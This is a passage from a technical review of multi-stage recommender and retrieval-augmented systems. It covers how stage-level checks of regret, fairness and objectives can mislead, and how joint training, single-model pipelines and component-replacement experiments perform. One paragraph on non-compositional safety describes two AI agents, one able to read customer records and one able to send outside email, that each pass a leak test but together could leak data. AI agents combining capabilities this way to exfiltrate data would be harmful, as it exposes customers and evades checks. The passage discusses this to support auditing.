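In both cases the regret split assigns the whole loss to candidate generation, but it doesn't show what to change there. Engineers could give the generator another feature, change its training data or move items between pools. Hron and colleagues had the system learn the pools, so that each generator specialises in the items it handles well. On the Amazon data, this beat random pools in most settings, though not always when training examples were scarce.

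They chose the examples to make the methods fail. The models are linear, the system recommends a single item, and they describe the pools as close to the worst possible. They expect similar results for more complex models but have not proved this, and they had no production system to test.

A newer theorem, from *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026), does not assume linear models. It applies when a team picks a candidate generator by a standalone score, such as recall, that ignores what the ranker can do with the candidates. Whenever one generator scores higher than another, there is a possible recommendation problem in which the higher-scoring generator offers only worthless items and the other offers an item with the maximum reward. The right measure of a generator is the value of the best item in the set it passes on. Optimas, a training method for compound systems, similarly tries to keep each stage's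 score aligned with the system's score.

### Two good learners in a deadlock

Recommenders also have to explore by sometimes trying items about which they have little data. LinUCB, a standard exploration rule, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's estimated reward and picks the item with the highest total. It is close to the best possible rule for a single-stage system, but Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* that it can fail badly when both stages use it separately.

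Their example has three items worth 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. The first generator can propose only the first item, and the second chooses between the other two. This time all the models use the same features. But the ranker has been in use much longer and has accurate estimates, while the generators start with no data.

When the second generator proposes its item worth 3/4, the ranker recommends it and the system receives feedback. The generator's uncertainty bonus then favours its other item, worth 1/4. The ranker's estimate for that item is already accurate, so it recommends the first generator's item instead. Because users never see the poor item, the second generator gets no feedback on it, remains just as uncertain about it, and proposes it again. The system can keep receiving a reward of 1/2 per round when 3/4 was available.

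In their simulations, this got worse the better trained the ranker was, so improving one stage increased the system's error. The generator is following a near-optimal rule, but the regret split would again put the loss on candidate generation because the best item doesn't reach the ranker. The ranker has information that the generator needs and can't get. Hron and colleagues broke the deadlock with three extra lines of code. After the generator put forward an item, it copied the ranker's estimate for that item whenever the ranker was more certain.

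If both stages start with the same data and features, the two-stage system behaves exactly like a single-stage one. A test with freshly initialised models could therefore pass, even though the product would fail once engineers replaced the generators and kept the old ranker.

### Four books

An auditor may want to know whether a system has some property, such as giving different groups of authors equal exposure, rather than how much reward it earns. Checking one stage at a time can mislead, although it is tempting because different teams often own the stages. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example of four books. One model predicts the chance that a reader clicks on a book, another predicts the rating if the reader clicks, and the system ranks books by the product of the two predictions.

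| Book | Author | Click prediction | Rating prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| B | Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C | White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| D | White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Ranking by clicks gives the order B, D, C, A, and ranking by ratings gives A, C, D, B. Each list has one book from each group in its top half, so each model passes the check. Ranking by the product of clicks and ratings puts both books by white authors first.

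Each book's two predictions add up to 0.5, so if the system added them, all four books would tie. Multiplying favours books whose two predictions are close together, which in this example are the books by white authors. This preference comes from the line of code that multiplies the predictions, not from either model, so a check of the models alone would miss it. The system has a good reason to multiply, since the chance of a click times the rating after a click gives the expected rating, while ranking by clicks alone would reward clickbait.

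### When fairness does carry over

Wang and colleagues also prove that balanced components give a balanced product if the logarithms of the scores, and the sums of those logarithms, are symmetrically distributed within each group. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If two groups have the same median log score on a component, half of each group's items are above that median, so each group gets its fair share of the top half of the list. Equal medians in the components don't usually give equal medians in the sum, because medians, unlike averages, don't generally add up. But in a symmetric distribution the median equals the average, so under this condition equal medians in each component guarantee equal medians in the product.

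The books meet the symmetry requirement, since any two numbers are symmetric around their midpoint. They fail the median requirement because the two groups' medians match on the raw scores but differ on the log scale. Both raw medians are 0.25. On the log scale, the median of 0.1 and 0.4 corresponds to 0.2, and that of 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.245. An auditor who compared log scores would have found a gap in each model before anyone combined them. The scale for a stage check should match the way the system combines its scores. X's feed adds weighted predictions, so an auditor should compare raw scores there.

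### Testing repairs before making them

The symmetry condition can fail in practice, so Wang and colleagues devised a test for existing systems. They simulate a repaired component by giving each item in one group the score of the similarly ranked item in the other group. Then they recompute the final ranking and measure the remaining gap, without retraining any model.

In artificial data, one group scored higher on both components. The gap in exposure was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means equal exposure and 1 means one group gets all of it. When the two scores were independent, repairing one component left a gap of 0.49 or 0.37, depending on which, and repairing both almost closed it. In a second dataset, items in the lower-scoring group that did well on one component tended to do badly on the other, and repairing both components still left a gap of 0.25. This is probably because the group's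 opposing scores partly cancel, so its items cluster in the middle of the list while the other group's items fill the top places.

They also tried a cruder repair, which puts each group's scores on a common scale. In the second dataset, applying it to one component cut the gap to 0.23 or 0.15, depending on which one, but applying it to both left a larger gap of 0.39.

Results were better on real data. On a public German credit dataset, with a ranking built from four factors, the gap between men and women fell from 0.22 to 0.17 with the best single repair and to 0.07 with all four. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google, then tested a large production recommender with one component for clicks and two for user satisfaction. Here they measured how often the system ranked a clicked item above an unclicked item from a different group. The rate was 59% when the clicked item came from one group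 and 74% when it came from the other, a gap of 0.155. They simulated repairs, and later retrained the components with a penalty for unequal accuracy.

| Component repaired | Gap in simulation | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | – |
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

Repairing the components independently removed most of the gap, as the simulation had predicted. The simulation was much less useful for deciding which component to repair first. It ranked the first satisfaction component as the best single repair and the second as the worst, but retraining reversed that order. Although the retraining used slightly different data and the differences are small, a team that relied on the simulation to set priorities would have started with the least helpful repair.

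The method of repair can matter too. One simulation also nearly closed the gap, but accuracy for the better-served group fell from 74% to 65%, a loss that measuring only the gap would miss. These results come from one product whose components were mostly correlated with one another, which makes fairness more likely to carry over from the components to the whole system.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

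The idea that fair parts can make an unfair whole came to recommenders from work on classifiers. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) start from the principle that people who are alike for some purpose should have similar chances of an outcome. They then consider two advertisers competing for one slot on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to reach each of them 50% of the time. A seller of household goods, who always wins when both bid, bids on one person 80% of the time and on the other 20%, because their shopping habits differ. The first person sees the job advertisement 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and the second 40% (0.8 × 0.5), even though each advertiser treats people who are alike for its purpose the same way. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such cases exist whatever rule decides the winner when both bid.

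The employer could react by bidding more for women until men and women see the job equally often. If the other advertiser is targeting new mothers, the extra job advertisements will mostly reach women without children. The advertising would then pass a check by gender, even though mothers still don't see the job.

A system can also fail a group check when little is wrong with it. In one of their examples, half of one group has a 100% chance of acceptance and the other half 50%, while everyone in a second group has 75%, so the group averages match. If everyone applies twice and needs one success, the first group's average rises to 87.5% and the second's to 93.75%. Yet individuals' chances are closer together than before, because the lowest has risen from 50% to 75% while the highest is still 100%.

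*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), which the same two researchers wrote with Jagadeesan, studies pipelines in which one stage selects a group and the next scores its members. It points out that a person's score can depend heavily on who else is in the group. An employer could give everyone the same chance of a place on a training course but put some people into much stronger classes, where they are less likely to stand out for promotion. The paper constructs selection methods that remain fair under a range of later scoring rules.

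A system can also be fair when one of its parts is biased. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked retrieval-augmented language models to name famous people, using questions for which a man or a woman would be an equally good answer. They scored the results from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women). The bias of the final answers rose roughly linearly with the bias of the embedder, the model that turns text into vectors for retrieval. Llama 405B on its own scored −0.57, and its answers reached zero only when the embedder favoured women, with a score of 0.32. An auditor who tested only the embedder would have rejected this one, even though it made the system neutral, and might have approved a neutral embedder that left the system biased.

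The right correction can also vary between topics. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a system two correct answers, one man and one woman, and measured which it named when it named only one. It favoured women on some topics and men on others. Across nine topics the average gap was almost zero, but the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was about 1.7 percentage points. Balancing men and women in the retrieved documents raised this to 1.9 points. Retraining the reranker separately for each topic, guided by the language model's own answers, cut it to 0.8. Using a single reranker for all topics brought no improvement. The gaps are small, but a system-wide average would have missed them because they cancelled out, so measuring only the final output can also miss problems.

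The same problem is starker for safety. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a counterexample with only three capabilities. One agent has the first, another has the second, and anyone with both can reach a third, forbidden one. For example, an agent that can read customer records and another that can send email outside the company might each pass a test for data leaks, but together they could leak data. Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, says that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have long known the pattern. In public benchmarks, 43% of multi-tool tasks had a step that needed several capabilities at once, though most such steps may be harmless. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that two agents can each be safe on every input alone but unsafe when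 they work together.

### Measuring what users receive

Since stage checks can mislead in either direction, one response is to measure the end result. In *From Models to Systems*, Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) argue for judging a recommender by the utility it delivers to different groups of users. Their main example is a job site whose models predict views, clicks and applications, though its purpose is to get people hired. Models that predict clicks equally well for everyone may still serve some people better than others.

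An invented example shows why. Job A has a 60% chance of a click and a 10% chance of an application. Job B has a 20% chance of a click and a 30% chance of an application. These predictions are correct for every user. One group of users values a click at 1 and an application at 0.5, so job A is worth 0.65 to them and job B 0.35. Another group values a click at 0.5 and an application at 2, so job A is worth 0.50 to them and job B 0.70. If the site uses the first group's weights for everyone, it recommends job A to all users. The first group gets its best option, but the second gets 0.50 when it could have had 0.70, even though no model made an error.

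Sites often use one set of weights for everyone because setting them by demographic group could itself count as discrimination. Hsu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting gap in utility between otherwise similar users in different groups. One term comes from errors in the models and grows with the difference between the groups' preferences. The other terms measure how far the site's weights are from what each group wants, and better models don't reduce them. Because this is only an upper limit, it identifies possible sources of a gap but doesn't prove that a given site has one.

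They also prove that if candidate generation finds better items for one population than for another, some of the gap in utility remains even when every later model and weight is ideal. This remaining gap is the fairness counterpart of the regret due to candidate generation.

The proposed remedy adjusts the weights by repeated trial to find settings that raise both average utility and equality between groups. It was tested on three public datasets and one artificial one, starting from models that already met a group fairness standard. It gave more equal results than random search or a search for utility alone in every case, though on one dataset average utility was slightly lower than with random search. The experiments used simulated differences in preferences, so they don't establish how much real groups differ.

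Their measure also leaves out the people whose items are ranked. The four-book ranking might suit every reader and still push non-white authors down the list, which a measure of readers' utility would not detect. An auditor has to decide whose outcomes count before choosing what to measure at the end of the pipeline.

### What an auditor can do with stage checks

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components alone, without understanding the whole system, can't safely support either a positive or a negative verdict on the system's fairness. The counterexamples support this conclusion even though their set-ups are artificial, because one possible failure is enough to disprove a general guarantee. The positive results hold only under certain conditions, and an auditor who relies on them has to check that the product meets those conditions. Proposition 1 applies only to a ranker whose guarantee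 survives any selection of candidates. The symmetry theorem covers scores that are multiplied or added, and it counts only places in the top half of the list, whereas in most feeds the first place is worth far more than the tenth.

Stage checks are still useful for finding where to look. In the Google recommender, each of the three components had its own gap, and removing all three gaps removed most of the overall gap. A sensible audit would first measure the final output for each group and topic that matters, then examine the stages to explain the results. It would test repairs both individually and together, since two components with opposite biases may be cancelling each other out. The formula that combines the scores also needs its own test.

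The regret split extends to longer pipelines if the auditor records the best item still available after each stage. In the bank's help assistant, staff could rate how well the best remaining page answers the question about card payments abroad. If that rating is 1 after the search and 0.2 after the compliance rule, the rule caused a loss of 0.8. This shows which stage removed the good page, but not whether keeping it would have changed the answer.

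Bank staff can read the discarded pages, but a feed's auditor would need the rewards of items that users never saw, and the logs may contain almost nothing about them. Chapagain measures how weak this evidence is by comparing how often the old system showed an item with how often a proposed one would. If the old system showed it to one user in a hundred and the new one would show it to half, each record in the log has to count as fifty. The upper limit on the estimate's variance, which is its average squared error, grows in proportion to the average square of that ratio, so a few rarely shown items can determine the result. The logs give no direct evidence about items that the old candidate generator never passed on, so someone would have to show them to users to learn their rewards.

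## Deployment tests of giving all stages one objective

If conflicting stage objectives cause losses, an obvious remedy is to give every stage the same objective. Some companies keep their stages and train them to agree, while others replace most of the pipeline with a single model. The best evidence comes from A/B tests on live traffic, which can show that a change raised watch time or revenue but not which part of the change was responsible. Company staff ran all the live tests described here on their own products, using metrics the companies already wanted to raise.

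### Teaching one stage to anticipate the next

Two stages can rank advertisements differently even when the components of their scores seem to agree. *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage* (Gu and Sheng, 2022) shows this with three advertisements, which the pre-ranker and the ranker both score by multiplying the bid by the predicted chance of a click.

| Ad | Bid | Pre-ranker's click prediction | Pre-ranker's score | Ranker's click prediction | Ranker's score |
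|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Both click models put the ads in the same order, and both stages use the same bids, but the final orders are opposite. A pre-ranker with room for two ads would drop the ad that the ranker scores highest.

Gu and Sheng studied this problem in the display advertising of a large Chinese e-commerce platform. They found which ads the ranker would choose if it could score everything the pre-ranker receives, then measured the share of those ads that the pre-ranker passes to the ranker. The ranker is too slow to score everything during a live request, so they reran each request on a separate copy of the system with no time limit. The existing pre-ranker passed 64.1% of those ads to the ranker.

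They then gave the pre-ranking stage each of the ranker's parts separately. The ranker's click model alone raised the figure to 95.6%. The ranker's bids alone, which the platform adjusts for each request, raised it to 85.9%. These gains add up to 53 percentage points, but the figure could rise by only 36, so the two mismatches overlap, and the gain from fixing one depends on whether the other is already fixed.

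The old click model had trained only on ads that users had seen, but users never see most of the ads it scores. Gu and Sheng retrained it to reproduce the ranker's click predictions, including those for ads that users had not seen. The share rose to 79.7%, and in a live test clicks per impression rose by 6.7% and revenue per impression by 5.5%. Of the five pre-rankers they tested, those that agreed more with the ranker also produced more revenue.

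Agreement is a limited goal, though, because a pre-ranker that perfectly copied a bad ranker would score 100%. Gu and Sheng also warn that making all stages consistent could favour items that users already see often.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Full Stage Learning to Rank*, argue that an early stage should rank items by

(chance that later stages keep the item) × (user's interest in the item).

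Suppose one video has an interest score of 0.9 and a 10% chance of passing the later stages, while another has a score of 0.5 and a 60% chance. The products are 0.09 and 0.30, so the early stage should rank the second video higher. The method, which Kuaishou uses, learns this product from records of how users responded and how far each item got. Those records reflect the later stages' past selections, including any made by hand-written filters.

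This makes sense for the early stage, but it could mislead an auditor. If a later filter wrongly rejects certain videos, the early stage learns to stop fetching them. The filter's log then shows fewer rejections, so the filter looks less harmful than it is. Switching the filter off would not bring the videos back until the early stage was retrained.

Training all the stages together is harder, Zheng and colleagues note, because each stage's team can access and control only its own data.

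### Training two stages together

In *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train the stages with a shared loss based on an item's chance of surviving all of them. If a good item has a 90% chance of passing candidate generation and a 20% chance of passing the next stage, its overall chance is about 18%. Cutting off a sorted list is not smooth, so they use a smooth approximation that lets backpropagation adjust both models from the same error.

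The shared loss lets the stages divide the work of rejecting unwanted items. If the first stage gives an unwanted item only a 1% chance of passing, its chance of surviving both stages can't exceed 1%, so the loss barely trains the second stage to reject it too. The method, LCRON, also gives each stage its own loss, because the shared loss gives a weak training signal when an item's chance of survival is close to zero.

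The LCRON paper tests its method on RecFlow, a public dataset of logs from every stage of Kuaishou's video recommender. With three stages, LCRON recovered 73.9% of the target items, compared with 73.3% for the next-best method and 71.9% when each stage was trained separately. But the next-best method ordered items better at every stage, so an auditor who compared the stages one at a time on that measure would have chosen the system that recovered fewer target items.

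In a 15-day test on Kuaishou's advertising system, LCRON raised revenue by 4.1% and conversions by 1.6% compared with a version of the method from Zheng and colleagues. For practical reasons, the live version trained only candidate generation and pre-ranking together, using the items the ranker had selected as targets. These two stages therefore shared the objective of passing along items the ranker would select, while the ranker's own objective did not change.

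In *UniRec*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tune the formulas that combine predictions into a score, as X's weighted sum does. To test whether the pre-ranker can simply copy the ranker's weights, they gave the ranker weights of 1.5 for a click, 2 for a like and 3 for a long view, then tried many combinations in the pre-ranker on 10,000 requests. The combination that best reproduced the ranker's order differed from the ranker's own weights, because the two stages receive different candidates and their predictions differ in quality. Two stages with the same stated objective can therefore have different revealed objectives.

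UniRec replaces each formula with a small neural network and trains the two networks together. For each pair of items that reaches the ranker, the pre-ranker learns which one the ranker scored higher, without having to match the scores themselves. It also learns from the ranker's individual predictions. The two networks share a set of learned descriptions of users and items, so training either one affects the other.

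On RecFlow, the rank correlation between the pre-ranker and the ranker was 0.60 with UniRec and 0.52 with COPR, which trains only the pre-ranker. EMER, which tunes only the ranker's formula, beat UniRec's other rivals on one measure of ranking quality, but its ranker's order was almost unrelated to that of the unchanged pre-ranker, with a correlation of −0.04.

Kuaishou tested UniRec on 5% of its traffic for nine weeks. In the last week, total watch time was 0.675% higher than with the existing formulas, time in the app was 0.616% higher, and the number of active users was 0.189% higher. The company has since deployed it fully.

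Joint training also worsened watch time's bias towards long videos, because both stages could now exploit it together. Without a correction, videos of five minutes or more gained 25% in the final ranking over the baseline. Comparing each video only with others of similar length cut the increase to 3.2%. Stages that share a flawed objective lose the protection that separate objectives sometimes provide by offsetting one another's errors.

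### Optimas: a separate reward for each component

Systems built around language models are harder to train jointly because their components may have different kinds of settings, such as a prompt, a choice of model or the number of documents to fetch, and backpropagation can't adjust all of these. For each component, *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi et al., 2025) trains a reward model that scores the component's output by how much it should help the final result. Engineers can then improve each component against its own reward, using whatever method suits it.

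For this to work, the rewards must satisfy a condition called local–global alignment. For component k with input x and two possible outputs, y⁺ and y⁻,

if rₖ(x, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(x, y⁻), then E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻].

Here rₖ is the component's local reward, R is the score of the system's final output, and E is the average over random variation in the later stages. If one output of the component has a local reward at least as high as another's, its average final score must also be at least as high.

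To collect training data, Optimas runs the system up to component k and saves the state. It generates two outputs for that component, runs the later stages several times from each, and averages the final scores for each output. The reward model then learns to score the output with the higher average above the other.

In the bank's help assistant, the two outputs might be two lists of five pages from the reranker. Suppose the language model answers correctly four times out of five from the first list and once out of five from the second. The first list is preferred, even if customers would be more likely to click on the pages in the second. The reranker's objective would then be to support correct answers instead of attracting clicks.

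These preferences hold only for the system as it was when Optimas ran it. If the bank installs a language model that handles long pages better, a list that used to produce wrong answers may now produce right ones, making the reranker's reward out of date. A change to the reranker also gives later components inputs that their reward models were not trained on. After each change, Optimas refits the rewards on a small batch of new pairs and some old ones, which takes much less computation than retraining them from scratch.

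The learned rewards satisfy the condition only approximately. On held-out pairs of outputs, they scored the output that led to the better final result higher 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% to 91% across the five systems. Optimas therefore keeps a change only if it also raises the final score on a small validation set. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to judge the same kind of outputs, was right about half the time, no better than chance. This is a reason for auditors to be cautious about having a language model grade intermediate results.

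Wu and colleagues tested five benchmark systems, none of which was a live product. The systems handled product recommendation, medical questions, biomedical search, multi-step questions and writing code. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, with individual gains from 1.8% to 22.1%. For two of the tasks, however, the comparison did not use the highest competing score in their own results. Using the highest competing score for all five tasks gives an average gain of about 10.6%, which is still substantial.

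Aligned rewards also reproduce the faults of the final metric. In the system for multi-step questions, that metric penalised extra words, so one component's reward favoured short outputs and its optimised prompt limited their length. An auditor can detect this preference by lengthening an output and checking whether its local reward falls, but few ordinary pipelines allow this test.

### Replacing the pipeline with one model

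Kuaishou has also tried removing most of the stages. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) identifies "objective collision" as a problem in the company's old recommender. Hundreds of goals for users, creators and the platform entered at different stages. Even stages with similar goals conflicted, because their models differed in size and structure. When engineers fixed a problem at one stage, another would appear elsewhere, and they would add another patch.

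OneRec gives each video a code of three numbers, from a broad category to finer detail. One part of the model condenses a user's history, and another generates the codes of videos to recommend, much as a language model generates words. The model first learns from the videos that users saw in the past. The old pipeline chose those videos, so this stage can only teach OneRec to imitate that pipeline. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher reward, is intended to improve on it.

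OneRec now handles about 25% of requests in Kuaishou's main feeds. The company puts OneRec's operating cost at 10.6% of the old pipeline's. In a one-week test, time in the app rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% as statistically significant.

The baseline favored OneRec, however, because it included stale results. At busy times, the old system saves computing power by reusing results from earlier requests, and OneRec replaced some of this traffic. Compared with a group that always got fresh results from the old pipeline, OneRec's gains were 0.20% and 0.55%, and likes on Kuaishou Lite were 1.71% lower. OneRec's low cost is still an advantage, since running the old pipeline for every request would be expensive.

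The gains also depended on an extra step, in which a separate reward model chose among the videos that OneRec had generated. These are the changes on the main Kuaishou app compared with the existing system:

| Metric | OneRec alone | OneRec with reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% |
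| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |

With OneRec alone, users spent about as much time as with the old pipeline, but they liked, followed and commented less. The version that clearly outperformed the old pipeline is itself a short pipeline, with one model that proposes videos and another that selects among them.

*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Yandex Music system that also does both jobs. One model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a ranker. It reads the listening history once, generates up to 1,200 candidate tracks, and orders them with a built-in ranking module. In a test with 8% of eligible users in each group, the number of people who listened for at least seven minutes a day rose by 1.41%, and the share of unfinished tracks fell by 9.65%. Response times were similar to the old pipeline's.

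### One model, several objectives

When Kuaishou introduced OneRec, most of the old pipeline's many goals moved into the new reward system. The main reward is a score that a neural network learns from clicks, likes, viewing and other behaviour. Zhou and colleagues present it as a more personalised alternative to a hand-tuned sum, but they still adjust a weight for each behaviour when they train that network. An outsider would find these weights harder to examine than X's, because they affect the ranking only through two rounds of training.

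Because of the new design, more than half of the generated codes were invalid after reinforcement learning, meaning they matched no real video. Adding a second reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%.

A third reward contains a business rule. Without a filter afterwards, OneRec showed many more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other material. Kuaishou therefore set a maximum share for these videos and multiplied their reward by a factor below 1 whenever they exceeded it. Their exposure fell by 9.59% while watch time stayed stable. People still had to choose the limit and the factor, and there still had to be a way to identify content farms.

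Objectives also enter through the training data. In later training, Kuaishou discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest playing time. Even before the model calculates any reward, this favours whatever keeps people watching.

Kuaishou tried a single objective, the predicted chance that a user views a video. In one such test, watch time was 6.2% higher than with the old pipeline, but people viewed 13.9% fewer videos. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that longer watch time alone does not mean better recommendations. Reinforcement learning with the combined score as the reward raised both watch time and the number of videos viewed, but by less than 1%.

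Gryphon-v2 has separate objectives inside one model. Its generator learns to predict tracks that users liked or listened to for a long time. Its ranking module learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, which takes too much compute to run for every request, on several tasks. Fixed weights then combine the task scores, as in an ordinary ranker. Lipkina and colleagues compared both parts with the teacher on the same candidates. The top ten by the generator's scores included only 4% of the teacher's top ten, while the ranking module's included 57%. The two parts order candidates very differently even though they share one representation of the user's history.

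### What an auditor gains and loses

A single model makes some questions about objectives easier to answer. In the old Kuaishou pipeline, a rule against content farms could interact with hundreds of other goals at several stages. In OneRec, an auditor with access to the reward system can find the rule in one place, change its factor, retrain the model and measure the effect on the whole feed.

OneRec makes it harder to explain why a particular video did not appear. Pinterest's engineers could log what entered and left each stage, but OneRec's generator never produces a list of rejected videos. An auditor can therefore apply the regret split only at the boundary between the generated candidates and the final selection.

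With access to the model, an auditor could still calculate the probability that it would generate a given video's code. But Lipkina and colleagues warn that such probabilities may be a poor guide to relevance, and in Gryphon-v2 several tracks can share a code. A low probability could come from the reward, the discarded sessions or habits learned from the old pipeline, and separating these causes would mean retraining the model without each one in turn.

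The A/B tests can't fill this gap. Lipkina and colleagues note that their test measures only the effect of replacing the whole pipeline. They also did not check whether the new system concentrates listening on fewer artists or neglects less popular tracks. The reported gains are in listening and engagement, so a musician who lost listeners couldn't use them to find out why.

Frequent updates also make auditing harder. Yandex updates Gryphon-v2 about every ten minutes, using events that are usually less than an hour old, and refreshes the teacher daily. To investigate yesterday's recommendation, an auditor would need the exact version of the model that produced it. They would also need the teacher and training data from that time to explain how the model came to behave that way.

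## Experiments that repair one component at a time

Component replacement can show which stage limits a pipeline's performance, unlike an A/B test of the whole pipeline. Testers swap one stage's output for a better or corrected version, rerun the later stages, and measure how much the final output improves.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, turned this idea into a general method for deciding which component to improve. They credit earlier researchers, including Parikh and Zitnick (2011), with putting people in place of single components to measure how much each component's flaws reduced the system's performance.

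### Repairing an image captioner

The tested system writes captions for photographs and has three components, which its developers trained separately. A detector chooses words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe the contents of a photograph and gives each word a confidence score. A language model writes 500 likely captions from those words, without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

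Crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for small payments, corrected the output of each component. For the detector, they removed wrong words from the list and added missing ones. For the language model, they marked captions that made no sense or read badly, and the system discarded these. The workers did not see the photograph during this step, because the language model doesn't receive it either. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions by majority vote. After each repair, the later components ran again on the corrected output, and workers rated the new captions from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as satisfactory.

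These are the results for 1,000 photographs:

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain relative to no repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The designers had expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker. No later component can spoil a repair to the reranker, but such repairs can only help so much, because for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

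The single repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5. Repairing everything gained 29.1 points, so the repairs worked slightly better together than separately, unlike in Gu and Sheng's advertising test, where the repairs overlapped.

### Why blame is hard to assign

The quality of a trained component comes in degrees, but older methods of fault diagnosis assume that a part either works or doesn't. A detector may list most of the right objects but miss one and include a doubtful one, and the final caption may be partly right too. There is then no clear answer to which component failed, since all of them may have failed a little.

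The components are also entangled. In one case, the system's caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the word's low score. Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the three components' contributions to this error.

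A correct repair can make the final output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". Workers removed the word, but the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original. A later component may also have adapted to the usual mistakes of an earlier one, so that it performs worse when its input is correct.

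The same thing happened on a larger scale with verbs. Correcting the detector's nouns raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting its verbs lowered it to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, less than correcting the nouns alone. These drops are small enough to be chance, but the rating for language also fell when workers corrected the verbs. The language model often couldn't form a sensible sentence from the corrected verbs, and one caption was "A woman holding an office". An auditor who checked only the detector's word lists would have recorded the verb corrections as an improvement.

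### Giving a language model the right evidence

Component replacement is easier in retrieval-augmented generation because many test collections record which passage contains the answer to each question. In what researchers call an oracle test, testers can give the language model that passage and see which errors remain.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) does this for several stages of an agent that answers questions about a simulated retail business. The agent decides which sources to search, plans the steps, and carries each step's result into the next. The table gives its accuracy on questions that link two simpler ones, such as what the average rating is for the seller who presented a certain product.

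| Correct information supplied | Database questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 40.0% |
| Which sources to search | 52.7% | 43.8% |
| The plan of steps | 69.0% | 32.9% |
| The intermediate answers | 46.9% | 44.2% |
| The evidence for every step | 97.5% | 99.2% |

When given all the evidence, the agent made almost no mistakes, so Choi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding evidence rather than reading it. For a database question, though, the evidence for the last step may be nearly the same as the answer, in which case this repair replaces more than retrieval.

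Three of the partial repairs lowered accuracy. Some of this may be noise, since average accuracy on all questions at this level ranged from 43.6% to 47.4% over five ordinary runs. But supplying a correct plan lowered accuracy by seven points on text questions, and supplying correct intermediate answers lowered it by nine points on database questions. A correct plan can still require searches that the next stage does badly.

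Better retrieval helps only if the model can use the retrieved passages. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave ideal passages to models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters. On questions it was classed as not knowing, the largest model gave an exactly correct answer only 14.6% of the time. In most of the 2,588 failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Perfect retrieval would therefore add little for these models, though it would greatly improve Choi and colleagues' agent.

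Rerankers show a milder version of this interaction. In *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reranking improved answers more with Llama 3.3 as the generator than with GPT-3.5. The task matters too. *MSRS* (2025) gave GPT-4o the ideal documents for summarizing meetings, but 60% of the summaries still left out several minor details and 35% left out several major ones.

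An oracle test also needs a control, because adding the right passage changes the prompt's length and topic as well as its content. For its control, *Tessera* (2026) added an arbitrary passage of similar length from the same web page as the right one. Accuracy stayed at the baseline with the arbitrary passage and was 16.7 to 50.3 points higher with the right one, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the passage's content made the difference.

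Other comparisons change more than one thing at once. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), one system received every article it needed plus 20 distracting ones, while the other had to search 609 articles. The paper warns that the gap between them measures the full effect of searching a large collection, because the two systems did not choose from the same articles.

### Relevant passages that do harm

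Most retrievers and rerankers learn to find relevant passages. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines relevance as a match in topic between question and passage, and utility as the passage's usefulness for producing an accurate and complete answer. In the bank's help assistant, the page about cash withdrawals abroad is relevant to a question about card payments abroad, but using it would make the answer worse.

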